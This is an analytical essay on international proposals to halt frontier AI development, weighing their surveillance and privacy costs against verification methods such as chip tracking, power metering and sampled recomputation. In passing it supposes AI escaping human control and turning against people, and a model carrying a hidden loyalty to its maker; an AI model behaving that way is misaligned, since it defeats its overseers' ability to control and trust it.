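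Scher and colleagues expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Wider groups that governments might consider include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, the million or so who work for the relevant hardware companies, and the people with basic technical knowledge of AI, who may number in the tens of millions.

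Who would need to be monitored depends on the kind of violation. A secret attempt to train a frontier model would need experienced staff and thousands of chips, and intelligence agencies would probably notice it. Scher and colleagues worry more about a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware. They might never have worked for a leading company, and a list of 5,000 names would miss them. A government determined to catch them would have reason to watch many more programmers and students.

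The research ban therefore makes the surveillance much narrower than Bostrom's freedom tags, but the surveillance might not stay that narrow. Governments could leave home computers alone while the ban worked well, because those computers would remain harmless. If some research got past the ban, governments would be under pressure to monitor both researchers and computers.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would control the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and MIRI says they may remain its only members. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the technical body's director-general, and approve surprise inspections. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that a small council can adapt quickly.

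The book's treaty gives other countries far more influence:

| | MIRI agreement | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | United States and China at first; others may join | The 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected states |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority |
| Meetings of all members | A review conference every three years | A conference at least once a year, with one vote per country |
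| Amendments | The Council decides for everyone | Any member country can block one |
| Budget | Council members pay | All members pay |
| Details of approved training runs | The United States and China receive them | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation |

The MIRI agreement's rule on amendments is hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of continuing consent. Members outside the Council may suggest changes, and the Council must send them its own proposals with an explanation. The Council can then adopt its proposals even if those members object, so a country could be bound by rules it didn't agree to when it joined.

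A country that objects may withdraw, but only after a year's notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to be difficult because if one country left to build superintelligence, others could follow. But the rule also takes away smaller members' main way of protesting against the Council.

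The consensus rule also creates a double standard. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of both Council members, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory, while other countries, such as Brazil, could not. The Council also decides whether a country has violated the agreement, so either member could prevent a formal finding against itself. Buchanan and Keohane would count this against the institution's integrity if a member used its veto to excuse conduct that the Council punished elsewhere.

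The two founders have other ways of checking each other. Both would run independent intelligence operations, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns, so China could discover an American violation even if the United States blocked the inspection. A third country has no right to the same information. It depends on the two governments to report on themselves and each other, and they may prefer to settle a dispute privately.

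The Council could acquire considerable power over member countries' economies. The draft lists, as one possible verification method, devices that would let the Council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. In an urgent case, the director-general could immediately lower the training limits or widen the research ban for up to thirty days, after which the change would need the Council's approval. The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Council can recall a director-general who performs badly, but the draft gives the other member countries no comparable way to replace the Council.

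### Countries outside the agreement

Critics object that a few countries could refuse to join the proposed agreement and build superintelligence anyway. MIRI concedes that a pause that does not cover every country cannot eliminate the risk, but argues that a coalition controlling the chip supply could make such a project slow and easy to detect. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that could not replace them would gradually fall behind.

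Besides the export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, members would need authorisation to sell any other advanced chips, including smartphone processors, to non-member countries. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from these countries. Researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

If these measures failed, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. They could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the host country had joined. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the proposed coalition as a defensive military one.

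Under the draft, force must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort, and it must stop when the threat ends. The attacking country must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. However, the other members agree in advance not to retaliate against measured actions. The Council reviews each action only afterwards, and a Council member that had ordered the attack could presumably block a finding that the attack was excessive.

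MIRI also proposes benefits that would make joining more attractive to a poor country, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the costs of monitoring. But Scher and colleagues also list as an incentive the ability to possess chips "without a protective response from other states", which amounts to freedom from attack. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a small country that joined for this reason would hardly have consented voluntarily.

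A regime to prevent human extinction may have to bind countries that reject it, and Scher and colleagues would say that a country building superintelligence imposes an even greater risk on everyone else without their consent. That is a good reason to let the coalition stop dangerous projects abroad, but a weaker reason to deny countries outside the Council a vote on the rules they live under.

### What would end the halt

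Scher and colleagues say the agreement should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI
- a consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence
- strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
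- a globally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously

World leaders might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

None of these conditions appears in the treaty text. The draft agreement lasts indefinitely, without needing renewal. Formally ending it would take an amendment that both Council members support, so either of them could prolong the halt even if every other country and most scientists wanted it to end. Scher and colleagues see the high bar as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. A long halt needs such protection, since companies would lobby constantly for higher limits. But a government that liked its control over computing could exploit the same rule to keep it.

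A fixed expiry date would not solve the problem, because it might arrive before the research had succeeded. The treaty could instead state the four conditions and require an independent scientific panel to report publicly on whether the world had met them. The Council could still refuse to lift the halt, but it would have to do so openly.

It is also uncertain how long the agreement would remain effective. In the version of the paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still describe the proposal as technically sufficient if governments implemented it "today". In their notes, they base this partly on the abilities of AI systems in August 2025 and warn that checking how people use more capable models might be impossible.

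### The reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues respond to the question "Won't this plan enable authoritarianism?" by admitting that the plan could be abused, but they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power more. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own residents, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents make the proposal less unusual, but they are unlikely to reassure someone who objects to the existing surveillance.

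The paper lists three kinds of safeguard for cases where the agreement expands a government's power at home: multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency. All three have some basis in the draft articles, though the basis for transparency is much weaker.

The agreement devotes more text to multilateral control than to any other safeguard. The American and Chinese governments, which are rivals, must agree on every major decision and approve each mid-sized training run, and both receive all the evidence. A single government therefore could not easily take over the technical body. But this does little for researchers whose own government is mistreating them, because each government enforces the research ban on its own territory and doesn't need the other's permission to punish its own citizens.

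The draft also limits the authority it grants. It permits research on particular applications and does not restrict small training runs. It caps surprise inspections at 20 a year in any one country and bars inspectors from removing data from training sites. However, the technical body can redefine restricted research and change the chip limit, subject to the Council's veto, and many details are left to unwritten annexes. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI, as a narrow ban would require.

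The draft agreement is weakest on transparency. Governments would disclose a great deal to the technical body, which would disclose everything to the United States and China, but the public would learn much less. A country that uses force must explain itself publicly, and the director-general may release detailed results of model tests if this seems necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. But the draft does not require the Council to publish its reasons for refusing a training run, banning a line of research or rejecting an inspection. Outsiders would lack much of the information that Buchanan and Keohane consider necessary for accountability.

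The draft does not provide for courts to supervise the new domestic agencies. It calls for governments to make penalties proportionate and to protect whistleblowers, but only governments can use its procedure for settling disputes. A researcher whose project the technical body had banned could ask that body to change its definition, but could not appeal to an independent tribunal if it refused.

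## Plan A and government access to AI use

Plan A would leave AI researchers much freer than the MIRI agreement would. They could keep teaching and publishing, and frontier developers would have to publish their training methods. The threat to privacy comes from the use of finished models. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that AI systems and robots do about 85 percent of all work there by 2035, measured by economic value. Much of that work would pass through data centres that American and Chinese inspectors can enter.

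### What the inspectors would check

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the scenario, lists its rules on hardware in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers such as Google do the same, and need further permission to resell their chips.
- Data centres register, accept inspections and show that they are well protected against cyberattack.
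- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Until engineers have developed it, cruder switches would do.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

According to Hamamoto, the search for existing chips starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $100 million). Within a year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That is 175 times the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 chips, so the search would at first skip most universities and small firms. To find the last half percent of the world's AI compute, governments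 offer money and legal amnesty to owners who come forward.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which they would then move to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", along with all new chips. In Hamamoto's slightly different reading of the scenario, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. On either figure, hardly anyone would still run a powerful model on hardware that governments could not inspect.

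Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. In the scenario's first year, the two governments pause all new training but let people keep using existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to verify that nobody is training new models. Better monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate.

The proposed method includes installing network taps, which copy the data that enters and leaves groups of chips. A separate server then reruns a sample of the work, an approach also considered in the MIRI agreement. The server needs the text of a conversation to rerun it. One person who worked on these checks has agreed that the possible leak of users' data is an open problem.

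### How little AI use would be private

The scenario's stated principle is that AI research becomes visible while inference stays private. A critic on the online forum LessWrong argues that the taps would make this principle nearly worthless because governments could read almost everything. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

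Plan A's main protection for users is zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store users' messages or the model's answers. The critic reports that the plan would cap the computing power providers may run worldwide at 100,000 H100-equivalents with zero data retention, 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention and 100 billion with none. Under the probabilistic version, users presumably could not be sure that a provider would delete any particular conversation.

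If providers used all three allowances in full, the total would be 100,100,100,000 H100-equivalents. The fully protected share would be

100,000 ÷ 100,100,100,000 ≈ 0.000001, or 0.0001 percent.

| Data retention | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total | Computing power in a world of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One chip for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic | 100 million | 0.1% | One chip for every 80 people |
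| No limit on retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | About 12 chips for each person |

These shares exaggerate the loss of privacy in ordinary conversation. Answering a question takes little computing power, and one chip for every 80 people could probably handle most of what people now ask chatbots. The shares also depend on the date. The threshold of 2,800 H100-equivalents implies that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents when the search begins, so the probabilistic allowance alone would equal more than a third of the world's AI compute. By 2034, when Hamamoto puts the scenario's total at 60 billion, the allowance would equal less than 0.2 percent.

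The critic's concern extends beyond everyday conversation to business and political planning. The plan would allow zero data retention only for comparatively weak models. If much stronger models gave the best advice, companies and political candidates would have to choose between getting that advice and keeping their plans private. Their rivals might use the stronger models, which would leave them little choice but to do the same. An opposition party would be in the worst position, because the government it was trying to defeat would have access to its plans.

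Zero data retention also protects users only against storage by the provider. A tap copies traffic in transit, so an official could keep a copy of every conversation even if the provider deleted them all as promised. To make AI use private, governments would have to restrict their own monitoring equipment as well as the records providers keep.

### Who would hold a government to its promise

The critic doubts that governments would keep to zero data retention, the plan's privacy rule, and points out that the plan has no way to make them. It does have elaborate safeguards to stop either side from breaking the rest of the deal. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side could disable or destroy the other's new AI data centres if the deal failed. Nothing similar protects zero data retention, which the critic calls "completely detachable" because the rest of Plan A would work just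 as well without it.

Incentives explain the difference. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, it would endanger the United States, which would have strong reason to look for the evidence. But the United States would lose nothing if China kept records of what its own citizens asked their AI systems, and it might prefer not to complain in case it wanted to do the same.

People's privacy would have some protection from foreign inspectors but very little from their own government. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would want the other's officials to read its citizens' messages, so each would insist on limits to what the other's equipment could reveal.

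Another LessWrong commenter extends this argument to any plan that manages AI without concentrating power. The commenter argues that every such plan has a similar version that gives the power to the people carrying it out, and that they would prefer that version and choose it. The commenter asks why China would agree to Plan A rather than to Plan A without zero data retention, and thinks that only an indefinite halt to frontier AI could avoid the problem.

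This argument assumes that everyone in a government has the same interest. In the United States, Congress could write the privacy rule into the law implementing the deal and let users sue if officials broke it. A president who wanted the data would then have to overcome the courts or persuade Congress to change the law. The commenter concedes that a very alert public could insist on such safeguards but doubts it would. Chinese users could not rely on independent courts or a legislative opposition, so the argument holds almost entirely for them.

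### Naam's constitutional objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, concluded that Plan A's restrictions violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Naam accepts the "anti-authoritarian intent" behind the plan but calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian. He supports third-party audits and wants AI safety measures that keep society decentralised and private, with power spread among private actors and governments.

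The stronger half of Naam's charge concerns the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The American government can now compel a company to hand over recorded AI conversations when it has good reason to suspect they contain evidence of wrongdoing. A commenter on LessWrong points out that an official without such a reason would have to lie to the company to get them. If the government had access through its own equipment, it would not need the company's help, and people outside the government might not know it had looked.

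His First Amendment charge has less force against Plan A than against the MIRI agreement, which bans some teaching and publishing. Plan A would stop developers from publishing the weights of new models, but people could still discuss and publish research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted much tighter limits on what researchers may tell each other. A plan author answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was still "open to" the tighter limits if the political will appeared and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

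Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A as written, but he thinks Naam compares it with the wrong alternative. Naam seems to imagine a world in which companies develop AI at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. Mowshowitz thinks that by default everyone would probably die. He also complains that Naam lists the values a plan should protect without proposing one, and he finds it unreasonable to compare limits on computing with the worst governments of the twentieth century.

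That last complaint is fair, but it does not address the Fourth Amendment point, because a search can be unreasonable even in a country that is nothing like a dictatorship. Mowshowitz's better argument is that the danger could justify an otherwise unacceptable intrusion. Whether it does depends on how likely the danger is. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very quickly, escape control and plausibly turn against people. He thinks diminishing returns make a sudden software-only takeoff improbable.

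Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggests that both sides of this dispute could agree now on events that would make them much more willing to accept a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a "super-pandemic". People who doubt the danger could accept this because they expect none of these events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have passed earlier red lines with hardly a second thought.

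### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander's essay on chip regulation responds to people who called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. He distinguishes between the direct and indirect harms of regulation. A ban on cocaine, for example, directly affects people who enjoy cocaine, and has indirectly led to police raids, street searches and drug cartels. He expects the direct harm of Plan A's chip rules to be a price increase of perhaps a few percent, which would soon be offset because the price of computing power falls by 30 percent a year.

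To judge the indirect costs, he compares AI chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and the pharmacies that buy from them must register with the American government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies must also protect their stock against theft. The system annoys doctors and patients, who have to fill in forms, sometimes miss prescriptions and occasionally face severe shortages. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people who don't make the drug hardly notice the rules. AI chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

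Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulation is. His first estimate was a rise from the 40th to the 75th percentile. A chip expert he consulted estimated a rise from the 20th to the 95th, and the estimate from Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable was the 60th to the 97th.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a register of chip factories leads to a police state, but a much weaker one to the critic on LessWrong, who objects to government access to what people ask AI systems. Alexander's list of rules covers factories, buyers and data centres, and he does not discuss whether taps in those data centres would expose users' messages.

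His own example supports the critic. American pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the state keeps records on patients as well as regulating factories. In Plan A, the AI user is in the patient's position, and a record of someone's questions to an AI system could reveal far more than a record of their prescriptions.

Alexander comes closer to answering the real objection when he argues that people already accept such surveillance. His bank knows where he bought a $9.99 sandwich, and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers, which drew little protest.

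AI companies read conversations too. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen of its staff had debated whether to tell the police but decided not to. Alexander says adopting Plan A, with its zero data retention, is the only way to end this kind of monitoring.

The Canadian case shows that AI conversations are already not private. The company decided, rightly or wrongly, not to tell the police what it knew, but a government with its own access would not depend on a company's decision. Plan A would end the monitoring only for weak models and within the caps, so users of the strongest models would still have no promise that their conversations would be deleted.

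### Phones and laptops

Alexander gives a more convincing answer to the fear that governments would have to license everyone's computer. An H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Linking many small chips instead is slow and inefficient. The largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's scale, and even it used proper AI chips.

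Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. He can just about imagine the Chinese government attempting this, but not in secret. The estimate supports monitoring large data centres but not ordinary devices, at least while training requires that much consumer hardware.

It would fall as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the share would shrink quickly:

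| Years from now | Share of today's phones and computers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 10% |
| 1 | 1.7 to 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.02 to 0.04% |

Plan A would slow progress in algorithms. Hamamoto says the scenario's governments favour larger training runs over better algorithms because they can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw an idea once it is known. The same governments also require developers to publish their methods, which would make any improvement available to people with unregistered hardware. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a deal of this kind would become impossible once a dangerous system could be trained on a university laboratory's computers, and that stopping technical progress altogether might need "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The proposed solution is to finish the work within a decade or two, before such training becomes possible.

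A boom in consumer electronics could also shrink the margin. If production were on course to reach about twice its present level, Plan A suggests considering either a cap on the number of ordinary consumer chips, with permits that companies could trade, or a redesign of the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Alexander expects consumer computing power to reach twice its present level in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven boom. He says buyers would pay a tax for a time but would never need a licence.

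A tax on laptops would not reveal anything about their owners, and neither would a chip redesigned to block certain work, as long as it did not report what its owner had tried to do. Owners would still lose some control over their own machines. Whether these measures led to surveillance would depend on how governments responded when people evaded them, for example by hoarding old chips or removing the restriction.

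### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models from 2030, but governments would not track down the ones people already had. Alexander acknowledges that the ban would reduce freedom. He says it has nothing to do with surveillance, because companies would stop training the models and nobody would search private computers for them.

He is right about how governments would enforce the ban, but he overlooks its effect on privacy. Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends no messages through a monitored data centre. A medium-sized company can do the same on its own servers, and small providers can rent out models on terms that protect their customers. Under the ban, people who wanted private answers would have to rely on increasingly outdated models as AI improved.

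A LessWrong commenter more sympathetic to Plan A doubts that this option is very important, because few people now use AI this way. The critic replies by comparing it to strong encryption. If only criminals and dissidents encrypted their messages, the police could single them out just for using encryption. When a reasonable share of the public uses it, it protects everyone who may need it later.

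Alexander next argues that open-weight models may disappear even without Plan A. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, a company may not want to give it away. Governments may also restrict them before then, since a developer cannot add safeguards to a model after people have downloaded it. The critic himself thinks such models are unlikely to remain available throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, but sees no reason to stop defending them. If they are going to disappear anyway, Plan A deserves less blame for the loss, though the people who lose them are no better off.

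To replace open-weight models, Plan A would require developers to publish their algorithms and would give other countries a share of computing power. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander sees two ways this could fail. A less idealistic government could pass the ban without the requirement to publish algorithms, and the United States could force foreign companies to block American users. He notes that people could get around such blocks with a VPN, which hides a user's location, and that only people with some technical skill could run an open-weight model anyway.

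Having ten companies would make it harder for one government to censor AI everywhere. It would do less for privacy, because all ten would run their models in inspected data centres. The sympathetic commenter hopes they would compete to protect users, since a shared cap on capability would leave them little else to compete on. European governments might set up reliable audits so that they could process state secrets without spying on one another. The critic doubts that foreign citizens would be allowed to use a service built for state secrets, and expects more from startups than from the European, Chinese or US governments. Europeans might well benefit from this competition, but it would not help American or Chinese users whose governments blocked foreign services.

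### Whether the alternatives are worse

Kokotajlo replied to the critic that surveillance risks would be even worse without the deal. He compared Plan A with three alternatives from the scenario: a race at nearly full speed, a race in which the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, and an American campaign to sabotage Chinese AI. He argued that under Plan A more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public would see far more of how it was trained and regulated, which would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. He thought only an indefinite halt could seriously be considered less frightening on this point.

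His argument works best against someone who expects privacy to survive a race. A government that controlled the only superintelligence would have little need to tap data centres to find out what its citizens were doing. But most of his reasons concern developers' secrecy, not users' privacy. If developers publish their training methods, outsiders have a better chance of discovering that a model has a hidden loyalty to its maker, but they don't learn whether an intelligence agency is reading users' messages. Plan A would also give both governments direct access to the hardware by design, while in a race they might not acquire it.

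Kokotajlo made a more useful concession when he said that Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. If so, supporters of the plan could drop the features that most alarm the critic, though doing so might be dangerous. When another commenter warned that terrorists would use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, a member of the scenario team agreed that they probably would eventually, but said the defences built in the early 2030s might be enough to prevent the worst.

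A larger allowance would still be only a promise, which governments could break. Kokotajlo accepted that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version that drops zero data retention. He asked whether this wasn't also true of every other plan, and whether the critic knew how to stop governments from being authoritarian. Nobody has a complete answer to that, but the choice of equipment can limit what an authoritarian government could misuse. A tap that sends officials only enough information to check for forbidden training would reveal much less than one that sends them readable messages.

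*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a design in which inspectors receive only signed hashes, short codes that don't reveal the messages. The data centre's operator keeps the readable text in case the inspectors want to check a sample. This would keep the messages from foreign officials, but the operator could not promise zero data retention, and its own government could order it to hand the messages over.

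## Ways to verify a cap without reading users' data

How much inspectors have to learn depends on what the agreement limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an agreement limited only the number of chips each company may own, inspectors would need no information about how anyone used them. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would look for undeclared ones.

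A cap on training is harder to verify by counting chips. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a company with 7,900 of them would need a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out larger runs by counting alone, governments would have to limit every company to roughly that many chips, which is probably too few to serve the users of a popular chatbot. If companies are allowed to own more, inspectors need some evidence of what the chips are doing.

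| Method | What inspectors see | What it could reveal about users |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Owners, sites and serial numbers | Nothing |
| Measuring power | Electricity use over time | How busy the data centre is |
| Slowing the links between chips | Cables and network equipment | Nothing |
| Recomputing samples of work | A pass or a fail, if all goes well | Full messages, if someone misused the facility |
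| Chips that record their own use | Signed records of code, models and data | Potentially everything, depending on the software |

### Counting chips

In a paper for the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track a random sample of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Each chip would carry a hard-to-fake identifier. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the chips between visits, and people with only a few chips might be exempt. Chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to trace.

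None of this needs new technology, and the main costs are inspectors' wages and travel. Governments have more to lose than users do, because an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The harder task is finding undeclared data centres. A state could build one underground or underwater, where it would be hard to see by satellite. Baker and colleagues therefore hope to rely partly on reports from the many people involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit the people who build and maintain data centres. Companies could be required to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. If all visits were the same length, an employer could not tell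 who had reported something.

Governments could arrange inspection visits quickly, and the inspectors would not need to read any users' messages. But a state might entrust a secret project to a small group of loyal people, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to reveal it.

### Power meters and slow links

A power meter shows how long chips have been active. Inspectors can compare that time with the time the owner's declared work should have taken:

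unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − declared FLOP ÷ (top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Its owner says the chips spent the month answering users' questions, which took 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). At 40 percent of top speed, this work would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the declared work would account for nearly all the chip-hours. At 50 percent, it would take 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the largest run that the MIRI agreement would allow.

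The inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently the chips were working. That is difficult because efficiency can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, according to Baker and colleagues. They also suggest comparing the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. For small margins of error, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. As of 2025, several of the underlying problems had no complete solution.

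A power meter also cannot show whether the owner declared the right number of operations. Power measurements are useful mainly for checking the total, alongside a separate check on the declared work.

The slow cables discussed in the MIRI agreement would make forbidden training impractical, so inspectors would have less need to detect it. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 100 megabytes a second takes 33 minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. The same link can send a long answer to a user, which might be 200 kilobytes, in two milliseconds.

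*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (first published in November 2024) considers dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Large training runs might then take 100 times longer. Companies could make this change in existing data centres, but inspectors would need to enter the building to check the equipment and to make sure later that nobody had replaced it.

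Of the methods that go beyond counting, slow links protect privacy best. They would also block large training runs that the regime permits, so companies would have to do those runs at separate sites. More seriously, developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that training across distant data centres will become possible with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, slow links would give much less protection.

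### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model at the start and end of each, along with the data used in between. It gives the inspectors a hash of these records, which would no longer match if the developer altered them. The inspectors then choose some segments at random, and a trusted computer repeats them and checks whether the results match the saved models.

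Inspectors have to choose the segments after the developer has made the hash, because a developer who knew their choice in advance could falsify the other segments. Two recent designs for other purposes use this order. *SciCheck* (2026), which is meant for checking scientists' training runs, draws its sample using a random number generated only after the scientist has committed to the records. *OVIG* (2026) selects the training intervals only after the company doing the training has committed to its evidence.

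Harack and colleagues propose keeping the data secret by using a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The developer's files and the inspectors' tests would go in, and only the result would come out. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspecting side provides and operates the computers, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building.

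A small sample can catch a large violation. Suppose inspectors check each segment of work with a probability of 1 percent, and a forbidden training run spans 500 segments. The chance of missing any one segment is 0.99, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or 99.3 percent.

| Segments in the violation | Chance of detection if every check works | Chance if half the checks work |
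|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.8% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors draw each segment independently, that the operator cannot predict the draw, and that the records were complete before the draw. Most importantly, it assumes that the operator has declared all its chips. This method cannot detect work on a hidden cluster, however many segments inspectors check, because that work is never in the draw.

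*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to the data entering and leaving a data centre. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Inspectors need the same number of checks however much traffic the site handles.

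Cankaya and colleagues' design, like the one in the working paper on MIRI's website, sends inspectors only hashes. The operator can monitor the cable to confirm that it carries nothing else, and neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with relatively low material costs. They leave searching for hidden chips and rerunning the work to others.

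Repeating the work exactly is also difficult. Computers round numbers, so the answer can change slightly if a chip adds the same numbers in a different order the second time. For inference, Baker and colleagues think operators could avoid this by recording every random choice, grouping requests in the same way and using whole-number arithmetic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to audit commercial AI services that allows small differences between results. Inspectors under a treaty who did the same would have to decide how large a difference could arise without cheating. An operator might also invent convincing records of work it had never done, and in 2025 researchers had tested their defences against this only in limited experiments.

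### The messages an operator would have to keep

Inspectors might examine only 3,200 records, but the operator does not know in advance which ones they will choose. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the operator stores everything for as long as the agreement requires. Like the design on MIRI's website, theirs leaves an archive that the operator's own government could demand. Expense would not prevent the operator from keeping this archive, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing it with a large model.

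They suggest several ways to store less data. Operators could delete the data after a few days if the inspectors found nothing wrong. Large customers could store their own records, and small customers might not have to store any. The inspectors could also pick from the hashes soon after receiving them, so that the operator saved only the chosen messages. *SciCheck* treats training records similarly. After each draw, the scientist keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest.

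Deleting conversations promptly would be much better than archiving them permanently, but even a small sample would eventually include conversations from most regular users. If the operator kept 1 percent of conversations for inspection, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 99.3 percent chance of having at least one kept.

Governments could avoid most of this problem by requiring training and inference to happen at separate sites. Sites that served users would have slow links, which inspectors could check without reading any messages. Inspectors would rerun samples of work only at the training sites, which would not need to hold users' messages unless a developer was training on them. This arrangement would work as long as slow links prevented large training runs.

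### Chips that record their own use

AI chips could also produce the evidence themselves. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could record which code, model and data the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. A signed record could then show that a chip had run only an approved model, without revealing users' messages.

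Some of this technology is already in use. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

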